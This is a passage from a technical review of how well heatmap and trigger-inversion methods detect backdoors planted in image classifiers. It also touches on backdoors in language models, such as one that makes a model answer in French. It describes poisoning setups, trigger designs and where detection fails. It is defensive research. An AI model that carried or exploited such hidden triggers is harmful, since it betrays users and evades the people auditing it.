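Grad-CAM's score is no better than chance. For a nine-pixel trigger, picking nine of the image's 1,024 pixels at random would give an average IOU of about 0.005. Grad-CAM's coarse grid partly explains its low score. In the usual CIFAR-10 version of ResNet-18, the last layer has a 4 by 4 grid, so each cell covers 64 pixels and the trigger fills only a small part of one. But the grid isn't the full explanation, because nine pixels picked at random from the correct cell would still score about 0.08, and Grad-CAM also scored 0.0000 for white squares of 4 by 4 and 5 by 5 pixels. Either its heat was mostly in other cells, or the software chose among equally hot pixels in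 a way that happened to miss the trigger.

Grad-CAM can evidently locate a small white-square trigger in one CIFAR-10 network and miss it in another. In Hoang's network, which probably has a finer grid, it put more heat on the white square than on the object before the backdoor removal.

Input gradients and guided backpropagation have identical corrected scores for every trigger, to three or four decimal places. The two methods should produce different maps, so the software probably computed ordinary gradients for both. If so, the results for guided backpropagation, and perhaps for Guided Grad-CAM, are unreliable.

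Feature ablation's accuracy varied widely with the size of the trigger. Its IOU on CIFAR-10 was 0.49 for a 3-by-3 square, 0.98 for a 4-by-4 square and 0.67 for a 5-by-5 square. On traffic signs, the 4-by-4 square scored 1.00 and the other two scored 0.42 and 0.52. Scores like these would result if the method blanked out 4-by-4 blocks of pixels and one block happened to coincide with the trigger. LIME may have a similar advantage, because it cuts the image into patches and a bright white pattern is easy to separate from the rest of a photograph.

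### Trigger generalisation

Ya and colleagues also questioned scoring heatmaps against the planted trigger, because this assumes that the network learned exactly that trigger. A network might instead rely on one edge of the square, and a heatmap that highlighted only that edge would then be correct but get a low IOU. The network might also respond to patterns in other places, which the researchers call trigger generalisation.

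In one test, three trigger inversion methods each searched an ordinary backdoored CIFAR-10 network for triggers 1,000 times from random starting points. A pattern counted as effective if its loss for the target class was less than 1.5 times that of the planted trigger. All 3,000 patterns were effective, but only 42% of those found by Neural Cleanse, 19% by TABOR and 10% by Pixel Backdoor had an intersection over union (IOU) above 0.3 with the planted trigger. On traffic signs, between 83% and 90% of effective patterns met a lower threshold, an IOU above 0.18.

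These figures may exaggerate how far the backdoor itself generalises, because some of the patterns, like the alternative triggers of Abad, Franch and colleagues, might also fool a network that was never poisoned. Ya and colleagues acknowledge that such patterns are very hard, perhaps impossible, to distinguish from backdoor triggers, and they did not run the same search on a clean network.

The heatmap methods did much worse on synthesised triggers than on planted ones. For three synthesised triggers on CIFAR-10, LIME's IOU was 0.07, 0.20 and 0.31, compared with at least 0.96 for the planted triggers. Occlusion ranged from 0.06 to 0.55. For one pattern, no method had an IOU above 0.07. The synthesised patterns may be harder to cut out of an image than a compact white shape, or the network may use only some of their pixels.

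Ya and colleagues then trained networks that respond more narrowly to the planted trigger. In each round of training, they search for an effective trigger with little or no overlap with the planted one, and teach the network to ignore it. With *x̃* for an image with the planted trigger and *x′* for the same image with the other trigger, the loss is

$$L(f(x),y) + L(f(\tilde{x}),t) + L(f(x'),y)$$

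The first two terms are the ordinary loss for training a network with a backdoor, and the third trains the network to predict the correct label *y* when the other trigger is present. On CIFAR-10, the number of effective patterns that Neural Cleanse found fell from 1,000 to 63, and all 63 overlapped the planted trigger. Clean accuracy fell from 91.73% to 78.33%, which matters little because the network is used only to test heatmaps.

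On these networks, LIME still scored at least 0.96 on CIFAR-10, and Grad-CAM at most 0.045. Trigger generalisation is therefore a poor explanation for Grad-CAM's low scores. Ten people who graded ten sets of traffic-sign heatmaps also ranked the seven methods in the same order as the new test. This agreement is limited support for the test, because people can see where a white square is but not what the network uses, and would naturally prefer maps that highlight the square.

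### Replacing the hottest pixels

Yang and colleagues' benchmark, BackX, relies more on what happens to the network's answer. They argue that a good test should meet four criteria: it should leave the network unchanged, keep the test images similar to the training images, have a correct answer to compare with, and use a score that responds to small changes in the heatmap. Many older tests fail one of the first two. Blacking out important pixels produces images unlike any the network was trained on, and retraining on such images changes the network being explained. They rate BackX 3.5 out of 4 on these criteria.

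BackX starts with a triggered image *x̃* and its clean original *x*. It selects the hottest *k* per cent of pixels, marked by a mask *S*, and restores those pixels from the original:

$$\hat{x} = \tilde{x}\odot(1-S) + x\odot S$$

If the heatmap has found the trigger, the repaired image *x̂* should no longer set off the backdoor. Yang and colleagues measure the attack success rate on the repaired images, where lower is better. They also measure trigger recall, the share of the trigger's pixels that the mask contains. When the mask and the trigger have the same number of pixels, a recall of *r* corresponds to an IOU of *r*/(2 − *r*), so finding half of the trigger gives an IOU of only 0.33.

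They also measure how much of the trigger's effect on the target class's score survives the repair:

$$\frac{f_t(\hat{x}) - f_t(x)}{f_t(\tilde{x}) - f_t(x)}$$

If the trigger raises the target class's score from 2 to 12 and the repair lowers it to 4, the ratio is 0.2, so a fifth of the trigger's effect remains. A similar ratio measures how far the true class's score recovers. Both are needed because repairing the pixels a heatmap selects can suppress the target class without restoring the true class. All nine methods tested were better at suppressing the target class than at restoring the true one.

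The nine methods belong to three families. Grad-CAM and FullGrad use the activity of convolutional layers, though FullGrad also includes gradients from the network's bias terms. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and Guided Grad-CAM are gradient methods. The third family is integrated gradients and three variants that use different baselines. The triggers were either a watermark at 50% visibility or an invisible pattern generated separately for each image.

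With the visible watermark, the gradient and integration families generally beat the Grad-CAM family. Gradient methods did best on CIFAR-10 and integration methods did best on traffic signs. The integration methods were also more consistent across datasets. With the invisible triggers, which covered more of the image, the Grad-CAM family was competitive. In tests on ImageNet, the results for Grad-CAM, FullGrad and input gradients changed noticeably with the network's architecture, while those for most other methods were stable.

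Making the trigger more visible did not make it easier for the methods to find, and sometimes made it harder. A practitioner therefore can't assume that a heatmap will highlight a trigger that is obvious to the eye. The share of poisoned training images had little effect on how well the methods found the trigger.

Taking absolute values improved the gradient methods' results but made almost no difference to Grad-CAM's. However, Yang and colleagues had removed Grad-CAM's final ReLU, so their Grad-CAM results do not directly apply to the standard version.

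For defenders, BackX recommends either detailed methods that average over many altered copies of the image, such as SmoothGrad, despite the computation they require, or a Grad-CAM map refined by a more detailed method, as in Guided Grad-CAM. BackX excludes LIME and occlusion, the two best methods in Ya and colleagues' corrected test, as unreliable and computationally demanding. Guided Grad-CAM is also a doubtful choice for checking a removal, because it relies partly on guided backpropagation, which failed the random-weights test.

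### Comparison with an edge detector

A patch pasted into a photograph usually stands out, so even a procedure that ignores the network might highlight it. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) used such a procedure as a baseline in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*. They mainly studied tools that generate possible triggers for people to inspect, but they first tested 16 attribution methods on images that already contained the trigger.

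Researchers planted backdoors in a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19 trained on ImageNet. Each trigger was a patch of 64 by 64 pixels showing a smiley, a clownfish, a green star or a strawberry, placed at a random position in an image of 224 by 224 pixels. For each trigger, they poisoned one in every 3,000 training images. They varied the patches' colours and blurred their edges so that the networks could not just learn to detect sharp edges. In the ResNet-50, the four triggers worked on 92% to 98% of images.

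Each heatmap was scored by its correlation with a map that was 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, and compared with the output of a simple edge detector. Over 100 images, occlusion was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five others, including input gradients and LIME, were modestly better than the edge detector on average. The remaining ten, including integrated gradients and Guided Grad-CAM, were not. Plain Grad-CAM is not among the methods named.

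An edge detector's output depends only on the image, so it would be the same before and after the backdoor is removed. If a heatmap locates a trigger no better than an edge detector does, its heat at the trigger could come from the image's contrast rather than the backdoor. This comparison is especially relevant to Hoang's white square.

Casper and colleagues' score favours methods that produce large, solid areas of heat. A heatmap that evenly highlights a random tenth of the patch's pixels and nothing else has a correlation of only 0.30 with the true patch. The correlation rises to 0.63 for a heatmap that evenly highlights a 96-by-96-pixel block containing the patch, even though more than half of that heat is on the background. Lin and colleagues' scoring would reverse the order, because a box around the scattered pixels would nearly match the patch, while the large block would have an IOU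 of 0.44. Gradient methods tend to produce scattered pixels and occlusion produces blocks, so part of occlusion's advantage may come from the way Casper and colleagues score heatmaps.

### Triggers in medical images

Medical images often have a standard format that an attacker can exploit. In *Evaluating Binary, Perlin Noise, and Physical Mark Backdoor Attacks*, Nikulins, Poļaka and Sudars (2026) planted three kinds of backdoor in ResNet-50 networks, each with the trigger in about 10% of the data. They examined the networks with input gradients, Guided Grad-CAM and a method that multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value.

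In brain scans, one trigger changed every background pixel from 0 to 1, a difference that people cannot see. It made the network report a tumour in every tumour-free scan that contained it. In the example shown, input gradients highlighted the altered background, but the other two methods highlighted other parts of the image. One of them probably failed because it multiplies by the pixel value, and a value of 1 is so close to zero on the scan's scale that the contribution is tiny however strongly the network responds. Someone who used that method to check a removal would have seen no highlighting in the background before or after.

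Input gradients also highlighted part of the background in a scan that had a real tumour and no trigger. Nikulins and colleagues interpret this as the network checking for the trigger. That is possible, but they don't show a map from a network without the backdoor, and that map might highlight the same area.

Their second trigger shifted pixels slightly according to a smooth random pattern and worked on 96% of test images. To test the heatmaps, they deleted or inserted pixels in order of heat, 250 at a time, and recorded the network's confidence for 25 images. The confidence curves were noisy for this trigger. The researchers suggest the distortion overlaps with the features the network uses for ordinary diagnosis, which would make the two hard to separate.

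The third trigger was real pen marks that doctors had left on skin before photographing it. The researchers found 335 marked images, of which 294 showed benign lesions, and labelled them all malignant. The trained network called 96% of marked test images malignant, and all three methods highlighted the pen marks. The deletion curves are weaker evidence than they seem, because the researchers replaced deleted pixels with white. The network classified a completely white image as malignant with 100% confidence, so deleting the pen mark also added evidence for the attacker's class.

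### Heat on a patch that does nothing

A heatmap can also make the opposite error. In *Xplain*, Kumari, Pegoraro and colleagues (2024) trained a network on images with two kinds of patch. Images with only a "decoy" patch kept their correct labels, while images with both the decoy and a true trigger had the attacker's label. The network learned the difference almost perfectly, with the true trigger causing the attacker's answer 98.35% of the time and the decoy 0.02% of the time.

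When both patches were present, integrated gradients and three of its variants put too much heat on the decoy. In a second experiment, each of two patches worked on less than 4% of images alone, but together they worked on 98.94%. The same methods gave misleading results when only one of these patches was present. Kumari and colleagues report that their method, Xplain, avoided both errors. They judged the maps by eye and gave no score for the heat on a decoy, so readers can't easily tell how large the errors were or how much better Xplain is.

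The decoy is a good model of a trigger whose backdoor has been successfully removed. Several removal methods, including the repair step of Neural Cleanse, train the network on triggered images with correct labels, which is how Kumari and colleagues made their decoy harmless. Heatmaps of a network trained this way might still highlight a square that no longer affects its answer. This could explain why heat remained on the trigger in Hoang's experiment, even if the backdoor was gone.

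Similar problems occur inside language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studies a backdoor that makes a model answer in French. It ranks the model's internal features by attribution, then tests them by changing them directly. The paper warns that a feature in a late layer can rank highly because it helps produce French text, even though changing it does not control the backdoor. Three such features in one model were among the 20 highest-ranked on 92%, 92% and 68% of prompts.

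### Recent tests outside image heatmaps

Attribution works much better when the trigger is a single word. *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) tests models that combine text and images, with the trigger in the text. Attribution ranked the trigger word first in 94.0% of cases in an image retrieval task and in 499 of 500 cases for Qwen3-VL. A trigger word in a short text is easier to find because there are few words to choose from, whereas a trigger in an image can have any shape and position. The paper used attribution to explain alerts from a separate backdoor detector, so the inputs already looked suspicious. In the retrieval task, the detector flagged 92.4% of triggered inputs and 9.93% of clean ones.

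Researchers also use planted backdoors to test training-data attribution, which looks for the training examples, rather than the parts of an input, that led to a model's answer. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) plants small corner patterns in 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and reports that one of its methods found the responsible images almost perfectly.

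In such tests, too, the result depends on which output the method explains. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) tests a method called TracIn on a backdoored language model. On a scale where 1 is perfect, TracIn scored 0.872 when it explained the model's score for the answer and 0.481 when it explained the loss on the whole response. To check whether the better version had found the cause, the study removed the 10% of training examples that this version ranked highest, and the attack success rate fell from 80.9% to about 5%.

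### Why the benchmarks disagree

The four main image tests recommend different methods:

| Test | Triggers | Main score | Best methods | Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues | Squares and other patches on ImageNet | Overlap of boxes, recovering rate | LIME by recovering rate, no clear winner by IOU | Covered the trigger on ResNet-50, often missed most of it elsewhere |
| Ya and colleagues | Small white patterns on 32-by-32 images | Overlap of the hottest pixels | LIME, then occlusion | Close to zero |
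| Yang and colleagues | Watermarks and invisible patterns | Attack success after repair, trigger recall | Gradient and integration methods | Usually behind for visible triggers |
| Casper and colleagues | Blurred 64-by-64 patches on ImageNet | Correlation with the patch | Occlusion | Only Guided Grad-CAM named |

The studies disagree partly because they tested different methods. Yang and colleagues, for example, could not have ranked LIME or occlusion first because they did not test them. The studies also used different scores, which reward scattered pixels, exact outlines or large blocks to different degrees. The size of the trigger relative to a method's grid matters as well, as the results for feature ablation show. Implementations of the same method can also differ, such as in whether they keep Grad-CAM's ReLU.

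The tests rank the methods differently, but no method reliably outlined every kind of trigger in any of them. Standard Grad-CAM did poorly on several networks whose backdoors worked almost perfectly. A published ranking is therefore a poor basis for trusting a heatmap of a particular network.

### Validating a method before using it on a cleaned network

Before removing a backdoor, a practitioner who has the trigger can test how well a heatmap method finds it. The test uses the backdoored network to make heatmaps for the target class on triggered images that the network misclassifies, with the same layer, output, treatment of signs and scale as after the removal. If these heatmaps don't highlight the trigger, a lack of heat after the removal isn't evidence that the backdoor is gone.

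If a method finds the trigger in all of five randomly chosen images, its true detection rate could still be as low as 55%, at the 95% confidence level. With 100 successes out of 100, the lower limit is 97%. Hoang's high trigger attention ratio before the removal, when the trigger was known to be there, is evidence in favour of Grad-CAM on that network, but it comes from only five images.

Replacing the hottest pixels with those from the original image, as BackX does, adds a test of cause and effect. If the network then returns to the correct answer, the highlighted area contained enough of the trigger to affect the output. The practitioner should also restore an equally large area chosen by an edge detector. If that works just as well, the heatmap is no more informative than the image's contrast.

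A method that passes these tests on a full-strength backdoor may still miss a weaker one, which a failed removal often leaves. To test for this, the practitioner can save copies of the network during the removal, as the average probability of the target class falls, and check whether the heat at the trigger falls with it. A method that highlights the trigger at a probability of 99% but not at 60% would make a half-finished removal look complete. To see how heatmaps show a trigger that has no effect, the practitioner can also make them for a clean network trained on some images that carry the trigger and their correct labels, like Kumari and colleagues' decoys.

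Even careful validation applies only to the trigger the practitioner used. In Ya and colleagues' experiments, LIME outlined the planted white patterns almost perfectly but missed most of the other patterns that triggered the same kind of network.

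## What heatmaps show when the trigger is unknown

The benchmarks that score heatmaps against planted triggers all use images that contain the trigger. Someone who downloads a trained network usually has only clean images, which do not activate a backdoor. Heatmaps of clean images can therefore reveal a backdoor only if it leaves some trace in them while inactive.

### Why a backdoored network can have normal heatmaps

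In the two-by-two network used earlier, channel *A* responds to the trigger and raises the airplane score with a weight of 2, while channel *B* responds to the animal with a weight of 0.5. On a clean picture of the cat, *A* has no activity in any cell, so the Grad-CAM map for "airplane" is

$$\text{ReLU}(2\cdot 0 + 0.5B) = \begin{pmatrix}1.5&0.5\\0.5&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The weight of *A* multiplies zero, so the map would be the same for any value of that weight, and also if the network had no channel *A*.

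Gradient methods can miss the backdoor for a similar reason. A ReLU neuron outputs zero until its input passes a threshold, so well below that threshold a small change to a pixel doesn't change its output. A neuron that responds only to the trigger therefore contributes nothing to the input gradient of a clean image. Integrated gradients can also miss it because they follow a path from a black image to the clean image, and no image along that path contains the white square that acts as the trigger.

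In real networks, unlike in this example, training on poisoned images changes many weights slightly, and the neurons that detect the trigger may stay weakly active on clean images. For example, Grad-CAM maps of the textbook's marker network usually highlighted the marker's position even in clean images. Experiments are therefore needed to determine how much clean images reveal about the trigger.

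### Networks that rely on a tag, a stripe or a blur

In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied shortcuts that the user of an explanation method does not suspect. They trained networks to sort X-rays of hands into five bone-age groups, to grade arthritis in X-rays of knees, and to recognise ten breeds of dog. For each faulty network, they added one of three signals to the training images of one class: a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pair of vertical stripes, or a blurred background. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

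To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the signal *s* to images that the network had placed in other classes, and measured how many moved to the signal's class *j*:

$$P\big(f(x+s)=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big)$$

This is almost the same as an attack success rate. Networks counted as faulty if they scored above 0.85, and as normal if they scored below 0.1 for every signal and every class.

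The researchers then measured how similar the heatmaps were using the structural similarity index, which compares local patterns of brightness and contrast in two pictures and equals 1 if they are identical. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate, and anything above 0.75 as high. The table shows their results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task. The "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

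| Comparison | Input gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network with tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Normal network with tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against normal network, tagged images | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Faulty against normal network, untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

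The first row covers a checker who already suspects the tag. All four methods highlight the tag reasonably well, and results for the stripe were similar. For the blur, however, similarity to the ideal map was only 0.13 to 0.21 in the bone-age task, so even a checker who knew about the blur could not see from the heatmaps that the model relied on it.

The second row measures false alarms. Heatmaps from networks that did not rely on the tag still had similarity scores of 0.46 to 0.61 with the map expected from a network that did. For dog breeds, the input gradients of the normal networks were closer to the expected map (0.76) than those of the faulty networks (0.71). Part of this similarity may come from the large dark areas that sparse heatmaps share. Even so, heat on a tag is weak evidence that a network uses the tag.

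The last row covers a checker who has never seen the tag and has only ordinary X-rays. Adebayo and colleagues intended a high value here to mean that nothing in a faulty network's heatmaps would alarm the checker. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag or stripe, but three of the four values are below 0.4, which by their rule of thumb means the maps look rather different. To tell whether the tag caused that difference, we would need the similarity between the heatmaps of two normal networks trained from different random weights. If that is also about 0.37, the tag has made no visible difference. The high value for guided backpropagation is less surprising, since that method failed the random-weights test.

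Two other kinds of explanation also depended on knowing what to look for. One was TCAV, for which the user supplies example images of a concept, such as X-rays with a tag. A simple classifier finds the direction in the network's internal activity that separates these images from others, and TCAV measures whether a small step in that direction raises the score of a class. It detected the tag and the stripe, but not the blur, when the researchers tested them as concepts. When they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, the scores of faulty and normal networks did not differ significantly.

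A variant called ACE finds concepts automatically by cutting images into segments. All of the examples contained the tag, but ACE picked it out as a separate segment in only 25% of them.

The other method ranks training images by their estimated influence on the network's output for a test image. When the test image was a tagged X-ray, the method ranked more tagged training images near the top if the network was faulty. But the user first has to choose a tagged X-ray as the test image.

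### What people concluded from the explanations

Measures of similarity between pictures may not predict what a person would notice, so Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told one randomly chosen group that the classifier might rely on irrelevant signals and told the other group nothing. Participants saw SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores, influential training images, or only the classifier's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

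| Explanation | Normal network, not warned | Normal network, warned | Faulty network, not warned | Faulty network, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Participants without a warning did not clearly reject the faulty network with any of the methods. Their median rating fell from 4 with predictions alone to 3 with each kind of explanation, and the researchers mark these results as statistically significant. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and the group that saw influential training images also gave the normal network a median of 3. Among participants with a warning, only the TCAV group rejected the faulty network, with a median of 2. The warned group that saw SmoothGrad heatmaps still gave it a median of 3.

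Only 51 of the 200 participants described themselves as machine learning researchers or practitioners, and 52 were unfamiliar with the subject, so specialists in backdoors might do better. The medians are also rough, since warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty network above the normal one.

The result can be reconciled with the husky and wolf study by Ribeiro and colleagues, in which nearly all the students noticed the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. The snow was in the pictures they examined, and the heatmaps highlighted it, whereas a checker with clean images would have to infer a trigger that appears in none of them.

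### Accidental shortcuts and planted backdoors

The faulty networks in these experiments behave much like backdoored ones, because adding a small signal sends most images to one class. However, they learned this from tagged images that were correctly labelled, whereas a typical attacker also changes the labels. The tag could also appear in a hospital's own test images, while a backdoor trigger is normally absent from clean data, and an attacker can choose one that is hard to see.

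These differences suggest that clean images reveal less about a backdoor than about an accidental shortcut. If every training image of a class has the tag, training does little to make the network learn what else those images have in common, and this could show in heatmaps of untagged images from that class. A network with a backdoor for "airplane" usually trains on thousands of images of ordinary airplanes and still has to learn to recognise them. However, Casper and colleagues note that networks tend to learn planted triggers especially strongly, which could make them easier than real-world faults for trigger-search methods to find.

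The boundary between backdoors and accidental shortcuts is not sharp. Reese and colleagues describe "natural Trojans", vulnerabilities that arise without tampering when a network learns patterns such as cows appearing mostly on grass, and warn that attackers can exploit these too. Finding a working trigger therefore reveals a weakness but does not prove that someone planted it. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) argues that defences against each problem could help with the other, though few studies have yet treated backdoors as shortcuts.

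### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the conclusion that explanations are uninformative about unknown shortcuts. They argue that the earlier similarity measures are hard to interpret, and use artificial heatmaps to demonstrate this. When they compared maps of faulty and normal networks on images without the shortcut signal, ideal maps scored 0.991 and maps of pure noise scored 0.996. Because the measure barely distinguishes perfect explanations from noise, it cannot show whether an explanation would help.

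Their alternative uses a classifier instead of a human reader. For each artefact (a small square, a stripe, or noise over the whole image), they trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind to predict, from a single explanation, whether the network it came from was faulty. They then tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The explainer divergence score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where random guessing would give 50%.

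The heatmaps came from integrated gradients. The images came from dSprites, a set of simple flat shapes, and 3dshapes, a set of simple rendered objects. For a checker without the trigger, the relevant results are those for images that do not contain the artefact:

| Images and artefact | Heatmaps, affected class | Heatmaps, other classes | Influential training images, other classes | Concepts, other classes |
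|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, square | 83.7% | 59.0% | 86.0% | 57.8% |
| dSprites, stripe | 90.1% | 68.9% | 82.9% | 59.6% |
| dSprites, noise | 85.7% | 61.0% | 70.7% | 65.2% |
| 3dshapes, square | 100% | 100% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| 3dshapes, stripe | 99.3% | 99.7% | 84.4% | 63.6% |
| 3dshapes, noise | 100% | 98.4% | 64.5% | 56.6% |

All of these results are above chance, so a shortcut can leave traces in explanations of images that do not contain it. On 3dshapes, faulty networks could be identified almost perfectly from their heatmaps, even when the images came from unrelated classes. Cardozo and colleagues add that people looking at those heatmaps would see no obvious sign of a problem.

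A checker could also combine many heatmaps from the same network. If each heatmap led to the right answer 59% of the time and the errors were independent, a majority vote over 101 heatmaps would be right about 97% of the time. But the errors are probably not independent, because some networks are likely to be harder to judge than others on every image. The 59% could mean that every heatmap contains a weak clue, or that a few networks are obvious and the rest look normal.

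The main limitation is that the artefact is "unknown" only in the sense that the images do not contain it. The classifier learned from 140 networks, half of which relied on that same artefact. A checker who could train 70 networks with the attacker's trigger would not need heatmaps to find it. A more realistic test would train the classifier on networks that rely on squares and stripes, then test it on networks that rely on noise. The experiment shows that heatmaps can contain evidence of a hidden shortcut, but not that a checker could find that evidence without examples of the shortcut.

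### Comparing a network with clean reference networks

In *Auditing Visualizations*, Denain and Steinhardt (2022) used a test that required less knowledge of the fault. They trained 12 normal ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet, differing only in random seed, and tested whether explanations of 24 abnormal networks stood out from explanations of the normal ones. Six of the abnormal networks had backdoors. Others were trained on images with the class number written in the corner, on images with blurred faces, or without any images of one class.

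For each image, they measured how far the suspect network's heatmap *z* was from the reference heatmaps *z_i*, relative to how far those were from one another:

$$A = \frac{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} d(z, z_i)}{\frac{2}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i<j} d(z_i, z_j)}$$

Here *n* is 12, and *d* is a distance designed to match human judgements of how different two pictures look. A score well above 1 means the heatmap is unusual. The denominator measures how much heatmaps differ between normal networks, which the bone-age comparison did not measure.

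The first test flagged a network if its average score over 50 ordinary images was higher than that of each of the 12 reference networks. The second test checked whether 40 images containing the trigger had higher scores than 40 ordinary images. Its result is an AUROC, the probability that a random triggered image scores higher than a random ordinary one, so 50% is chance.

| Method | Backdoored networks flagged from ordinary images | AUROC for triggered images |
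|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 95–99% |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 3 of 6 | 96–100% |
| Guided backpropagation | 4 of 6 | 100% |
| Integrated gradients | 1 of 6 | 94–99% |
| Caricatures | 6 of 6 | 37–93%, depending on layer and network |

Grad-CAM missed half of the backdoored networks when applied only to ordinary images, but it separated triggered images from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Both tests used the same backdoors, so the difference came from having the trigger in the images.

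The second test may overstate what the heatmaps contributed. Denain and Steinhardt always explained the class that the network predicted, so on a triggered image the backdoored network's heatmap explained the attacker's class, while the reference heatmaps usually explained the true one. Comparing the predictions of the 13 networks would have exposed the same images without heatmaps. But a different prediction does not guarantee a high score. For networks that had never seen one class, Grad-CAM's AUROC on images of that class was only 58–81%.

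Caricatures were the only method that flagged all six backdoored networks. A caricature is an artificial picture, rather than a heatmap, optimised to produce the same pattern of activity in one layer as the original image does. It may reflect changes in what the network detects even when those changes don't affect its answer. But caricatures flagged only one of the four networks that relied on a written class number, while integrated gradients flagged all four. No method flagged the network trained on blurred faces or any of the three with a missing class.

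Some of the results also depend on the distance measure used to compare pictures. When two alternative measures were tried on the six backdoored networks, guided backpropagation flagged one network with the first and five with the second, while Grad-CAM flagged three with each.

Denain and Steinhardt deliberately made the tests easy so that failures would be more informative than successes. The tests provided 12 clean networks with the same architecture and training recipe, which a checker rarely has. Half of the backdoors came from poisoning 30% to 50% of the training data, far more than is usual. If the three backdoored networks that Grad-CAM flagged were the heavily poisoned half, it flagged none of the others.

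### Building candidate triggers

Clean images do not contain the trigger, so a checker can try to reconstruct it. Automatic defences do this through trigger inversion. People can use feature synthesis, which generates images that push a network towards a chosen class and that a person might recognise. After testing 16 attribution methods, Casper and colleagues tested nine feature synthesis tools on a ResNet-50 with 12 planted backdoors.

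Four of the triggers were the patches from that earlier test. Four were styles, which gave the whole image a texture such as jaguar fur or wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects (a fork, an apple, a sandwich and a doughnut) that happened to be in the photograph. The styles worked on 82–100% of images, about as well as the patches, but the objects worked on only 31–43%. Half of the patches and styles worked only on images of one class.

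The nine tools differ mainly in how they keep the pictures recognisable. TABOR, a relative of Neural Cleanse, penalises large or scattered patterns. Feature visualisation looks for an image that strongly activates one neuron. Robust feature-level adversaries adjust the internal settings of an image generator instead of individual pixels, so that the patches look more like real things. SNAFUE, one of two tools the researchers introduced, starts from such patches, finds natural pictures that produce similar activity in the network, and keeps those that fool it best.

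The survey had 1,000 participants in ten groups of 100. Nine groups each saw ten pictures per trigger from a different tool, and the tenth group saw the pictures from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

The best single tool helped people choose correctly 49% of the time. If everyone who did not recognise the trigger guessed at random, people using that tool recognised it about 42% of the time. TABOR and two of the feature visualisation tools showed no convincing success. Combining all nine tools did best, though not by a statistically significant margin. No tool was generally successful with the style triggers.

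Someone checking a real network would have a harder task than the survey participants. The tools were given the correct target class and, for triggers that worked on only one class of images, the class of those images too. A checker who did not know the target would have to inspect pictures for all 1,000 ImageNet classes, or 10,000 pictures at ten per class, without the survey's list of eight possible answers. Every question also involved a real trigger, so the survey does not measure how often people would mistakenly recognise one in pictures from a clean network.

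### The 2024 competition and later results

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) reports on a contest to improve on these results. One challenge was to beat the 49% record, which an improved version of the generator method did. The other was to identify four secret object triggers in the same network, given their target classes. The triggers were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and the SNAFUE entry named only the spoon. Style triggers remained hard to identify.

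The two entries that named all four secret triggers both compared the suspect network with a clean one. The improved generator method used differences between the two networks' predictions to help select its patches. TextCAVs works with words instead of pictures. It uses CLIP, a network that matches images with descriptions, to turn a word into a direction inside the suspect network, and then measures how much a step in that direction raises a class's score. TextCAVs tried a long list of words from a language model and looked for those that affected the suspect network much more than a clean ImageNet network.

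TextCAVs partly overcomes the limitation that Adebayo and colleagues found in TCAV. The user no longer has to suspect that the trigger is a carrot or collect pictures of carrots, because the method can test a very large number of words. It still cannot find a trigger that no word on the list describes, and a faint pixel pattern may have no name.

Another entry, FEUD, was designed to make reconstructed triggers easier to interpret. Reese and colleagues explain that it first searches for a patch that produces the target class, then uses CLIP to describe the patch in words, and finally uses an image generator to redraw it more naturally. It had the second-highest recognition rate of the featured entries. The generator may add convincing details that the network does not respond to, so a checker should stamp the redrawn picture on clean images and test whether it still produces the target class.

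Automatic detectors do not need a recognisable picture. In the image-classification rounds of the TrojAI programme in 2020 and 2021, the best detectors based on trigger inversion reached an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.93, which means they rated a randomly chosen backdoored network as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one more than 90% of the time. Another team's inversion method scored only 0.61 to 0.71 in three of the four rounds, and the best inversion score in a later round, in September 2022, was 0.86.

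One of the successful methods, TopoTrigger, searches for several different candidate triggers, with a bias toward compact ones. A classifier trained on candidates from known clean and backdoored networks then predicts whether they were planted. Like the explainer divergence score, TopoTrigger depends on many example networks, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for each tenfold increase in their number.

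Large triggers and multiple triggers gave Neural Cleanse trouble, and Reese and colleagues also list triggers that resemble normal data as a weakness of inversion. Even a successful search may find something unrecognisable. In language models, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found mostly garbled strings that worked almost as well as the planted triggers. These strings are useful evidence of a weakness, but a person could not have recognised them as triggers without testing them on the model.

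### When the supplier is the attacker

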